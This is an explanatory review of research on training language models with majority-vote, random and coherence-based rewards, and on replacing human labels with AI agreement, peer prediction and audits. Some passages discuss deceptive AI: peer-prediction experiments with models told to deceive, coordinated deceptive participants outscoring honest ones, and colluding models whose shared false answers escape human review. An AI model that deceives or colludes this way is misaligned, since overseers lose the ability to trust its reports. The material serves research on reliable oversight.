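Training on majority votes can turn a wrong majority into a correct one. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites a TTRL run that raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample majority vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, so the vote must have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 of the 500 questions. A majority vote adds no information about its own question beyond what the model's samples already contain, and these corrections could not have happened if training only sharpened the answers to each question separately, as the sharpening theorem assumes.

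### Correct rewards from wrong labels

Zuo and colleagues noticed that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards, which they call a "lucky hit". Suppose eight samples answer 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 9, 11 and 7, and the correct answer is 7. The majority answer is 3, so the three samples that gave it are rewarded when they shouldn't be, and the sample that answered 7 gets no reward when it should. The other four samples get no reward, just as they would with the correct label, so four of the eight rewards are correct.

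Lucky hits are common when a model's mistakes are scattered. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The most frequent answer made up 16.6% of the model's answers, so even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it and were correctly scored as wrong.

The 92% is only about five percentage points higher than the accuracy of giving every response a reward of zero, which would have taught the model nothing. The untrained model answered these questions correctly only about 13% of the time, so zero would have been the right reward about 87% of the time. The remaining errors can also do harm. In the example, GRPO would give the sample that answered 7 an advantage of 2.65 with the correct label but −0.77 with the majority label, so training on the majority label would make the only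 correct answer less probable. Lucky hits limit the damage from a wrong label, but they don't explain how the model comes to prefer the right answer.

### An update is a sum over many questions

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers an explanation based on the whole batch of questions in a training step. The gradient for a response is a list of numbers, one per model weight, showing how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the response's probability. Moving the weights a small step in the gradient's direction makes the response more likely. GRPO multiplies each response's gradient by its advantage, adds up the results for the whole batch, and moves the weights a small step in the direction of the total.

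Because the reward affects only the multipliers, the researchers could record the gradients once and calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses.

All questions share the same weights, so a model's answers to one question change mostly through training on the others. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output on the three models the researchers checked. They also examined 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong, all from the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. They estimated that the update from majority rewards still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions, and that nearly all of this improvement came from the other questions in the batch.

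For example, suppose checking every case of a problem leads to the majority answer on most questions. Training will then make the model check cases more often. On another question, perhaps only three of 16 samples checked every case and found the right answer, so the majority label was wrong. As checking becomes more common, the right answer can still become the majority answer on that question.

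### Shrinkage and misdirection

The majority update can differ from the gold update in length and in direction. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* separates the two by writing

G(majority) = (1 − β) · G(gold) + E,

where E is perpendicular to the gold update. The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the majority reward fails to deliver. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of the gold update. Shrinkage alone only slows training down, much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection moves the weights somewhere the gold reward would not.

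Misdirection depends on how the errors from different questions add up. A hundred arrows of length 1 that point in unrelated directions have a sum of length about 10, because they mostly cancel. If they all point the same way, the sum has length 100. In a batch of B questions, of which a share ε have false majorities,

R² = ε · (s²ₑ/s²g) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ]/[1 + (B − 1)ρg].

Here sₑ is the typical length of one question's error, and sg is the typical length of its gold gradient. The number ρₑ measures how closely the errors of different questions align, and ρg measures the same for their gold gradients. Both are 0 when the directions are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

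The table applies the formula to a case in which 30% of majority answers are wrong, errors are as long as gold gradients, and ρg is 0.02.

| Questions in the batch | Misdirection if errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0) | Misdirection if errors share a direction (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 |

A larger batch averages out unrelated errors but not shared ones. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 on questions with correct majorities, while the alignment between majority errors was 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward.

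### The match with the gold update

The researchers compared the directions of two updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two gold updates from different sets of questions don't point in exactly the same direction, so the researchers split the questions in half and compared the majority update from one half with the gold update from the other. They then estimated what the cosine would be without the noise from the choice of questions.

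| Model | Gold compared with gold | Majority compared with gold | Majority compared with gold, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

An estimated cosine can exceed 1, the maximum true value. On all five models, the estimate is consistent with the two rewards pushing the model in the same direction on average. The margins of error are wider for the Llama models, at about ±0.07.

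These comparisons leave out questions on which all responses earned the same gold reward, because these contribute nothing to the gold update. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 questions, mostly ones that no sample got right. A developer without an answer key couldn't remove them. When the researchers put them back, the noise-corrected cosine was nearly the same, at 0.985, but misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra errors still seem unrelated to one another, but there are more of them to cancel.

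### Scattered errors and shared errors

The researchers then corrupted gold rewards in two ways, using the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one test, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine with gold, random flips | Cosine with gold, flips by length |
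|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If a fifth of the rewards are flipped at random, a correct response earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one earns 0.2. The difference between them falls from 1 to 0.6, so the average update is 60% as long but points the same way. Flipping rewards by response length adds a preference for short responses on every question, and these errors add up. When the length rule flipped about 30% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction.

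The majority reward was wrong for 7.5% of these responses, and its cosine with gold was 0.997. The test by length suggests that a similar number of errors could do far more harm if they had a common cause. This could happen if a model got many physics questions wrong because of one false belief, or if it started to answer "1" to everything.

### False majorities corrected on new questions

The gradient measurements cover single steps, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority rewards. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, nearly all of them absent from the training data. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps, it had become correct on 13 of those 66 and wrong on three of the other 68.

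Some majorities would change by chance in a new set of samples. To estimate how many, the researchers split the trained model's samples into two halves. Of the 55 problems with a wrong majority in one half, four (7.3%) had a correct majority in the other. By comparison, 19.7% of wrong majorities became correct after training, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the corrections.

Part of the improvement may come from learning to give a readable answer. The grading program could extract an answer from 67% of the untrained model's responses, and from 84% after eight steps of training with the gold reward. Unreadable responses score zero under either reward, which could also explain some of the match between the two updates. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the match was just as close at step 20.

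The gold reward produced a better model than the majority reward, even though their gradient directions were nearly identical. On all of MATH-500, majority accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the majority reward and to 84.5% with the gold reward. The gains in single-sample accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with the majority reward and 26.2 with the gold reward. The majority reward therefore taught the model to give its better answers more consistently, but did much less to increase the number of problems it could solve by voting.

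One possible reason is that errors from successive steps don't cancel completely. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the majority errors of two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the steps' errors were unrelated. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap with the gold reward, so the gap probably isn't caused by having too few questions per step.

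These training runs used one model and lasted only 26 steps, too few to reach the collapses that others saw after hundreds of steps. The measurements also used raw gradients, but the optimizer rescales gradients before updating the weights, which could change the direction of the update.

The study is also relevant to the proposal to take the vote only once, before training. At step 20, 33% of the original model's labels were correct, compared with 35% of new labels. But the old labels produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the new ones. Fixed labels may therefore become less useful as the model improves.

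### Improvement when there is no batch to cancel errors

He et al. found that a model can improve on other problems even when it trains on only one. They chose six problems on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's highest-reward response was usually wrong, and trained a separate copy of the model on each for 100 rounds. The copies became more confident in wrong answers to their training problems, but they learned to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong.

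Cancellation between questions can't explain this result, because each batch contained only one question. The reward was also the model's confidence rather than a majority vote. The two test problems were favourable cases, because the model's most confident responses to them were usually correct. Training may have brought out those answers simply by making the model more decisive in general. The experiment shows that training on a wrong answer can help on other problems, but we can't tell how often it does from two selected problems.

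Cancellation alone also doesn't easily explain the run by He and colleagues on 32 problems with false majorities. The model saw the same problems repeatedly, so the same errors could build up. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts trouble in that situation, yet accuracy on other benchmarks rose, so something other than the content of the labels may have helped.

### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with their answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. The table shows how much each reward raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, which started at 49.4%.

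| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| The majority answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin-flip reward produced about four-fifths of the gain from the majority reward. Training only on false majorities did even better. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the truth, so they reward mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that a response can match a label only if it gives a readable answer.

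Neither suggestion applies to random rewards. Shao and colleagues think that these rewards strengthen useful habits the model already has. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 included Python code, although it had no way to run the code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

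Random rewards are as likely to penalise a response as to reward it, so it is less clear why they would favour an existing habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but a token at 0.85 could rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping could therefore favour tokens that are already likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy no longer rose consistently but improved or worsened by chance from run to run.

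### Model family and test contamination

Random rewards helped the Llama and OLMo models in the same study very little, and made some of them worse. Shao and colleagues also found that TTRL often failed to help models outside the Qwen family, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Results from Qwen models alone are therefore weak evidence that a reward will work for other models.

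Qwen may also have seen the test problems during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems from a benchmark released after the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

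Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards and rewards for matching false majorities gave no reliable improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the untrained model did far better without the standard chat formatting.

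Memorisation is only part of the explanation, however. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, observed gains from random rewards in Llama models too. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn anything useful from it, and argue that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most responses are already correct.

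Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that argument in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by training two versions of OLMo-2-7B on identical responses with identical random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of the model's general training on text, and the later one came from early in the next stage, which used more carefully chosen data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the earlier version started at 2.5% and the later one at 13.5%. When both trained on the later version's responses, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Because the responses and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what each version had already learned.

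When the later version trained on the earlier one's responses, one of 16 runs reached 80.0% accuracy, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A developer would need labelled questions to find the successful run. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

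*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause of these gains as an open question. The gradient study provides some evidence that majority votes add something beyond those gains. Updates from random rewards had almost no average tendency towards the gold direction, while updates from majority rewards matched it on both Qwen and Llama models. But the researchers did not train Qwen3-4B-Base with random rewards for comparison, so some of the 13 corrected majorities might have appeared without any information from the votes. Several random-reward runs on the same model, tested on newly written problems, would give a better estimate of how much the votes add.

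## Tests of agreement as a replacement for human labels and grades

Most of the training experiments used mathematics problems with an answer key, so researchers could check the votes. Developers also need judgements for which there is no answer key, such as which of two responses is more helpful or whether a proof is sound. Several groups have tried to get these judgements from agreement, and some developers have used the resulting labels to train models they released.

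### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses a base model to label a whole dataset together. The model marks each item, which is a claim, as true or false. For example, a claim could be that a certain solution to a problem is correct, or that response A is more helpful than response B.

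ICM scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each one from the others. It hides one label, puts all the other items and their labels in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every item and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items),

where D is the labelled dataset, xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. Wen and colleagues call this sum mutual predictability. It has a loophole, because labels are also easy to predict if they are all "true". ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem correct. The full score is

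U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where I(D) counts the contradictions and α is a weight.

With 2,000 items there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM has to search for a good one. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the model's most probable label given the current labels, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, ICM keeps the change. If the score falls by an amount d, ICM still keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks during the search. Keeping some of these changes helps it escape a poor start. With the published settings, T is about 1.3 after 1,000 steps, so at that point ICM keeps 46% of changes that lower the score by 1 and almost none that lower it by 10.

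A majority vote compares only answers to the same question, whereas ICM needs just one label per item and checks how well the labels fit together across items. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. Given that one claim is true, the model can predict that the other is too, because both follow from the usual meaning of "harmless". This process can correct a label that the model would get wrong in isolation, but it can also overturn a correct label that doesn't fit the rest.

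### Comparison with correct and crowd-sourced labels

Wen and colleagues had Llama models learn from several kinds of labels and then tested them on new items. For one comparison, they took a majority vote among ten samples from GPT-4o.

| Task | Correct labels | Crowd workers' labels | GPT-4o majority vote | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
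| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM came within about one percentage point of correct labels on all three tasks that had them. On Alpaca it beat the crowd workers, but each training item had only one worker's label, while the test used the majority of four. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't show that mutual predictability is generally better than voting, because the votes came from a different model.

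The blog task is the best evidence that ICM can do more than imitate annotators. Five recruited people were right on 60% of the test pairs, while the model that learned from ICM's labels was right on 80%.

ICM fails when the model has no reason to think of the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM performed no better than chance. Agreement cannot reveal a private preference that the model has never encountered. The researchers therefore expect people to keep writing the principles that a model should follow and checking that it interprets them as intended.

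### Later tests of ICM

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. One of them was an original author of ICM. They compared a model given no examples in its prompt with one given many correctly labelled examples, and measured how much of the performance gap each method closed. A few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset, so much of the benefit came from showing the model what the task looked like. Feeding the model's own labels back to it as examples, and removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100%. Unlike ICM, this simpler method doesn't search for mutually predictable labels, though reusing the model's labels may make them more predictable.

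They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. A developer without the correct labels wouldn't know to stop at the peak.

A separate problem with the TruthfulQA result is that ICM's rule against contradictions used the dataset's answer key. The rule required answers to the same question to share a label whenever the key gave them the same one. If a question has four wrong answers and the model correctly labels one of them as wrong, the rule gives the other three the correct label too, even if the model could not have labelled them correctly on its own.

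Correct labels also gain an advantage when there are more of them. The original experiments used about 2,000 training items. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods improved little or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size. They suggest that the model learns something new from large sets of correct labels, whereas unsupervised methods only bring out knowledge it already has.

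*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherence can work. A large model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, most of which fail on new items. Preferring behaviour that is likely as a whole under the pretrained model rules out many of these bad fits. In this theory, pretrained models suit this role because they have learned from the largest available sample of text. That text contains many human judgements, so labels that look unsupervised still depend on what people have written.

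### Labels for opinions and moral judgements

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict how particular groups would answer survey questions. On an international survey, accuracy was 71.7% using examples with ICM's labels and 71.2% using examples with each country's real majority answer. On a survey of US political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Some groups benefited much less. Accuracy didn't improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil.

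Mahbub and colleagues then replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones, and the model's accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys. A model that reads examples in its prompt has to work out what they have in common, and scattered errors make this harder, even though they largely cancelled out in the gradient measurements. Coherent errors leave a clear pattern, which helps only if it is close to the intended one.

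In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to Norm Bank, a collection of crowd workers' judgements about everyday conduct. ICM labelled at least 81% of items correctly with each of four models, and training on its labels generally worked about as well as training on human ones. ICM was weakest on utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant, where it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B only from 52% to 60%.

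They also report that ICM cut the error rate on statements about human rights from the base models' 12% to 4.1%. Each statement says that some group has or should have a right, and failing to affirm it counts as an error. A labeller that marked every statement true would therefore score perfectly, so the improvement may come more from labelling the statements uniformly than from moral judgement.

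### Truth or common belief

Norm Bank's labels record its contributors' opinions, so a method that reproduces common opinion is correct on it. On questions of fact, reproducing common opinion could lead to errors. ICM selects whichever concept makes the labels most predictable, and that concept might be "what people would say", even when what they would say is false.

Suppose a model could label 1,000 claims according to either the truth or popular belief. It predicts each hidden label with probability 0.90 if the labels follow the truth and 0.95 if they follow popular belief. Mutual predictability is 1,000 × ln 0.90 = −105 for the true labels and −51 for the popular ones, so ICM favors the popular ones. Adding claims widens the gap, much as adding samples strengthens a wrong answer that is already the most common.

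One researcher raised this objection in a comment on the online forum post announcing ICM, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The researcher wrote that the important test is a situation in which an AI "knows very well what the humans want to hear" and believes something else.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this sort in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their methods included feeding a model its own labels, which takes less compute than ICM, but not ICM itself. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and other public statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to an arithmetic problem.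 The character was right only half the time, yet most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation or tense of a solution reduced accuracy much less, probably because those changes are less salient to the models.

The methods were also overconfident about questions without a factual answer. On a mixture of arithmetic solutions and political opinions, they gave both similarly extreme truth scores. Combining many predictors based on how much they agreed helped in some cases but did not reliably solve any of the problems.

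One reply is that human labels have the same weakness, since an annotator who believes a misconception will write it into the data. The blog task shows that a model can do better than the people who would otherwise label its data, but it doesn't test cases where people are confidently wrong and the model knows what they would say. TruthfulQA comes closer because it covers popular misconceptions, but the leak from its answer key weakens the evidence.

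Another reply is that people can still give the model its principles and check some of its labels. This is a good answer when those people can recognise a mistake. Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods are most useful where correct labels are unavailable, so a failure there could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

### Peer prediction

A model may also know the right answer and not report it. Economists developed peer prediction to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts the method to language models.

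Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, then estimates it again after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read earns

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

where the source is the participant being scored and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. The participants take turns in both roles, and nobody needs the correct answer.

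Unlike a majority vote, which rewards a model for matching the others, peer prediction rewards a model for helping to predict their answers, even when it disagrees with them. For example, a clear solution to a tricky problem may help the expert guess where weaker models will go wrong. Like the "surprisingly popular" rule, peer prediction uses information that a vote count leaves out. It can also score long explanations that a program couldn't count as votes.

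The theory assumes that participants and experts share the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, which means that no participant can expect a higher score by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium has a higher expected score. But "honest" here means reporting one's own belief, so the scores discourage lying without correcting mistakes that all the models share. If every model has learned the same wrong date for a treaty, they can all report it honestly, and for an expert that doesn't know the date, each answer will be an excellent predictor of the others.

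Models trained on different data are unlikely to share all their beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows beliefs to differ. It requires many participants and experts: about 1,500 of each if the two measures of variability in the formula both equal 1, questions have four options, and honesty must score within 0.1 of the best possible score with 95% probability. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert. A smaller group may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

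In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using quality ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

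Small experts were often better than large ones at exposing deception. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can already predict most answers, so it learns little from another participant's. A weak expert relies more on what it reads, so a misleading answer hurts its author more.

The peer prediction scores were less reliable as a measure of correctness. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 when it had 3 billion, and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter judge that simply rated the answers reached 0.24. The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some labels.

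The method may also need an honest majority. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deception scored higher than honesty when two or three participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honesty mostly still scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The incentive theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone, not participants who coordinate.

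### Developers' accounts of consensus labels

Wen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, also compared ICM with the company's human labels. They used a faster version of ICM to choose the better response in 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on those choices, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained another assistant using a reward model trained on human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

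Another Anthropic reward model gave these scores, so they don't directly show what people would have preferred. Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models on a labelled benchmark, where the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better than the ICM one. The ICM model averaged 79%, six points above one trained on only 512 human labels. The original announcement reported that an assistant based on a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, outperformed its human-supervised counterpart, but this advantage disappeared with the stronger model.

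*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the Chinese company Baidu for training a model to choose the better of two responses. The model judges each pair eight times, and each vote counts as +1 for one response or −1 for the other. The pair's earlier labels are scored the same way. The average vote is added to the average earlier label, and the sign of the total decides the new label. For example, a five-to-three vote for the first response contributes 0.25. If the earlier labels average −0.5, the total is −0.25, so the label goes to the second response even though it lost the vote. Earlier labels can therefore prevent a brief swing in the model's judgement from immediately changing what it learns.

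Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.9% before training, 72.5% after training on human labels, 71.7% with an ordinary majority reward and 73.5% with Baidu's method. Liang and colleagues describe the method as needing no human annotation, but they report in an appendix that they removed every pair on which all eight judgements matched the human label. That selection requires human labels, so the experiment doesn't show what the whole procedure would achieve without them.

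DeepSeek gave agreement a larger role in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a November 2025 report on a model that writes and checks proofs. Human experts graded proofs to train a grading model, which then assessed each new proof many times. When an assessment reported a fault, further samples checked whether the fault was real, and a majority had to confirm it. If enough of the assessments with the lowest grade were confirmed, the proof received that grade. A proof with no confirmed fault received full marks. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

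The report says that this process completely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training, and that quality checks found the automatic grades well aligned with experts' judgements, but it doesn't give the rate of agreement. It also says that an earlier change raised the average quality of the grader's written assessments from 0.85 to 0.96, though a model measured that quality. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. That score is strong evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show how many automatic grades were right. If all the samples overlooked the same gap in a proof, the proof would have received full marks.

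Microsoft used agreement to select questions for the synthetic training data of Phi-4, a model it described in a December 2024 technical report. The developers collected questions from websites and forums and sampled several answers to each. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, they treated the majority answer as correct when choosing responses for training. The report gives Phi-4's benchmark scores but not the accuracy of these majority answers. Discarding unanimous questions also removed any unanimous mistakes, but the majority answer to a remaining question could still be wrong.

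### Sending uncertain items to people

Developers can use human labels for only some items. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) describes a way to decide which of an AI judge's verdicts to accept. The judge sees examples of different people's preferences and imitates several annotators. If enough of the imitations agree, the method accepts the verdict. Otherwise, it sends the item to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, the method gives no verdict, and a developer can ask a person.

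A small set of human-labelled items is used to set how much agreement among samples to require. This threshold guarantees, with high probability, that accepted verdicts match human preferences at a chosen rate. In one test on Chatbot Arena, which collects people's preferences between chatbot responses, the method kept agreement with people above 80% while giving verdicts on almost 80% of items. GPT-4 rarely reached 80% agreement with people when it judged every item. The guarantee applies only to items like those in the labelled set, and a target of 80% allows a fifth of the accepted verdicts to differ from people's.

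Asking people about uncertain items can also improve training. Mahbub and colleagues found that, for groups the model knew little about, human labels on the questions where ICM was least confident helped more than the same number on arbitrary questions. These labels don't correct opinions that the model confidently attributes to the wrong group, because the method selects only questions where confidence is low.

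To measure a new model's accuracy with fewer human labels, a developer can have an AI judge grade every answer and people grade a random sample, then use the differences between the judge's grades and the human grades on that sample to correct the judge's average. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction of this sort can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

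If the judge's grades have correlation ρ with the human ones, the best correction multiplies the number of human grades needed by 1 − ρ². Suppose the model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of its answers correctly. The correlation is highest if the judge's only mistakes are to reject correct answers, and ρ² is then 1 − 1/(2 × 0.9), or 0.44. A developer who needed 1,000 human grades would still need about 560. If half the judge's mistakes were to accept wrong answers, the developer would need about 800. As both accuracies rise together toward 100%, the largest possible ρ² approaches one half, so the developer would still need at least half the human grades.

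The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no more accurate judge. It applies equally to a panel's majority verdict if the panel is no more accurate than the model under test.

### Errors on which every judge agrees

Sending only disputed items to people leaves every unanimous error in place. Suppose a panel grades 10,000 items and unanimously agrees on 7,000, of which 3% are wrong. Even if people grade all 3,000 disputed items correctly, 210 errors remain. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, about one in eleven unanimous labels was wrong. Models that shared a motive to mislead the developer would also agree, so people would never review their false answers.

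*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) measures how many errors remain among the items on which judges agree most. It also tests SCUR, a risk score that needs no labels. The score is based on how uncertain the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the others' votes would predict and, where the data allow, how much the verdict depends on conditions such as the order of the responses. The table shows the majority vote's error rate on all items and on the half that each method rates as safest.

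| Benchmark | All items | Half with the most agreement | Half with the lowest SCUR risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 23.0% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| HaluEval (detecting made-up content) | 19.4% | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 25.2% | 19.5% |

If a developer accepted the half of the panel's judgments with the most agreement and people corrected the rest, 21% of the panel's errors on MMLU and 37% on Chatbot Arena would remain. With SCUR, about 14% and 28% would remain. Some of the Chatbot Arena errors may only be differences in taste.

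SCUR can catch some unanimous errors. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, all the judges chose the response that people had rejected, but SCUR flagged the item because the verdict was unusually sensitive to the conditions. SCUR would still miss an error that all the judges make confidently, whatever the order or instructions.

### Auditing unanimous items

To find out how often unanimous verdicts are wrong, people have to check a random sample of them. They should label the sampled items without seeing the panel's verdicts, which could bias their labels. Checking only suspicious verdicts would miss the most convincing errors.

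Checking a few hundred unanimous verdicts can be enough to put a useful upper bound on their error rate. If 1% of them were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Finding no errors in 300 checks therefore bounds the error rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, finding no errors in n checks gives a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 error-free checks. One error in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

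For the panel with 7,000 unanimous items, an audit of 300 that found no errors would still allow up to about 70 errors in the full set. But if the true error rate were 3%, the chance of finding none would be only about 0.01%. The number of checks depends on the bound the developer wants and hardly at all on the number of unanimous items, so a larger dataset needs a smaller share of its items checked.

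A low average error rate can hide a subject on which the panel is always wrong. If that subject makes up 0.5% of the unanimous items, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. A developer who is worried about one subject in particular, such as drug doses, should audit it separately. A new panel or a new kind of question also needs a new audit, because the old bound applies only to the population the sample came from.

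The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 300 items bounds the true rate at about 2% instead of 1%. If they share the panel's misconception, they may find no errors however many items they check.
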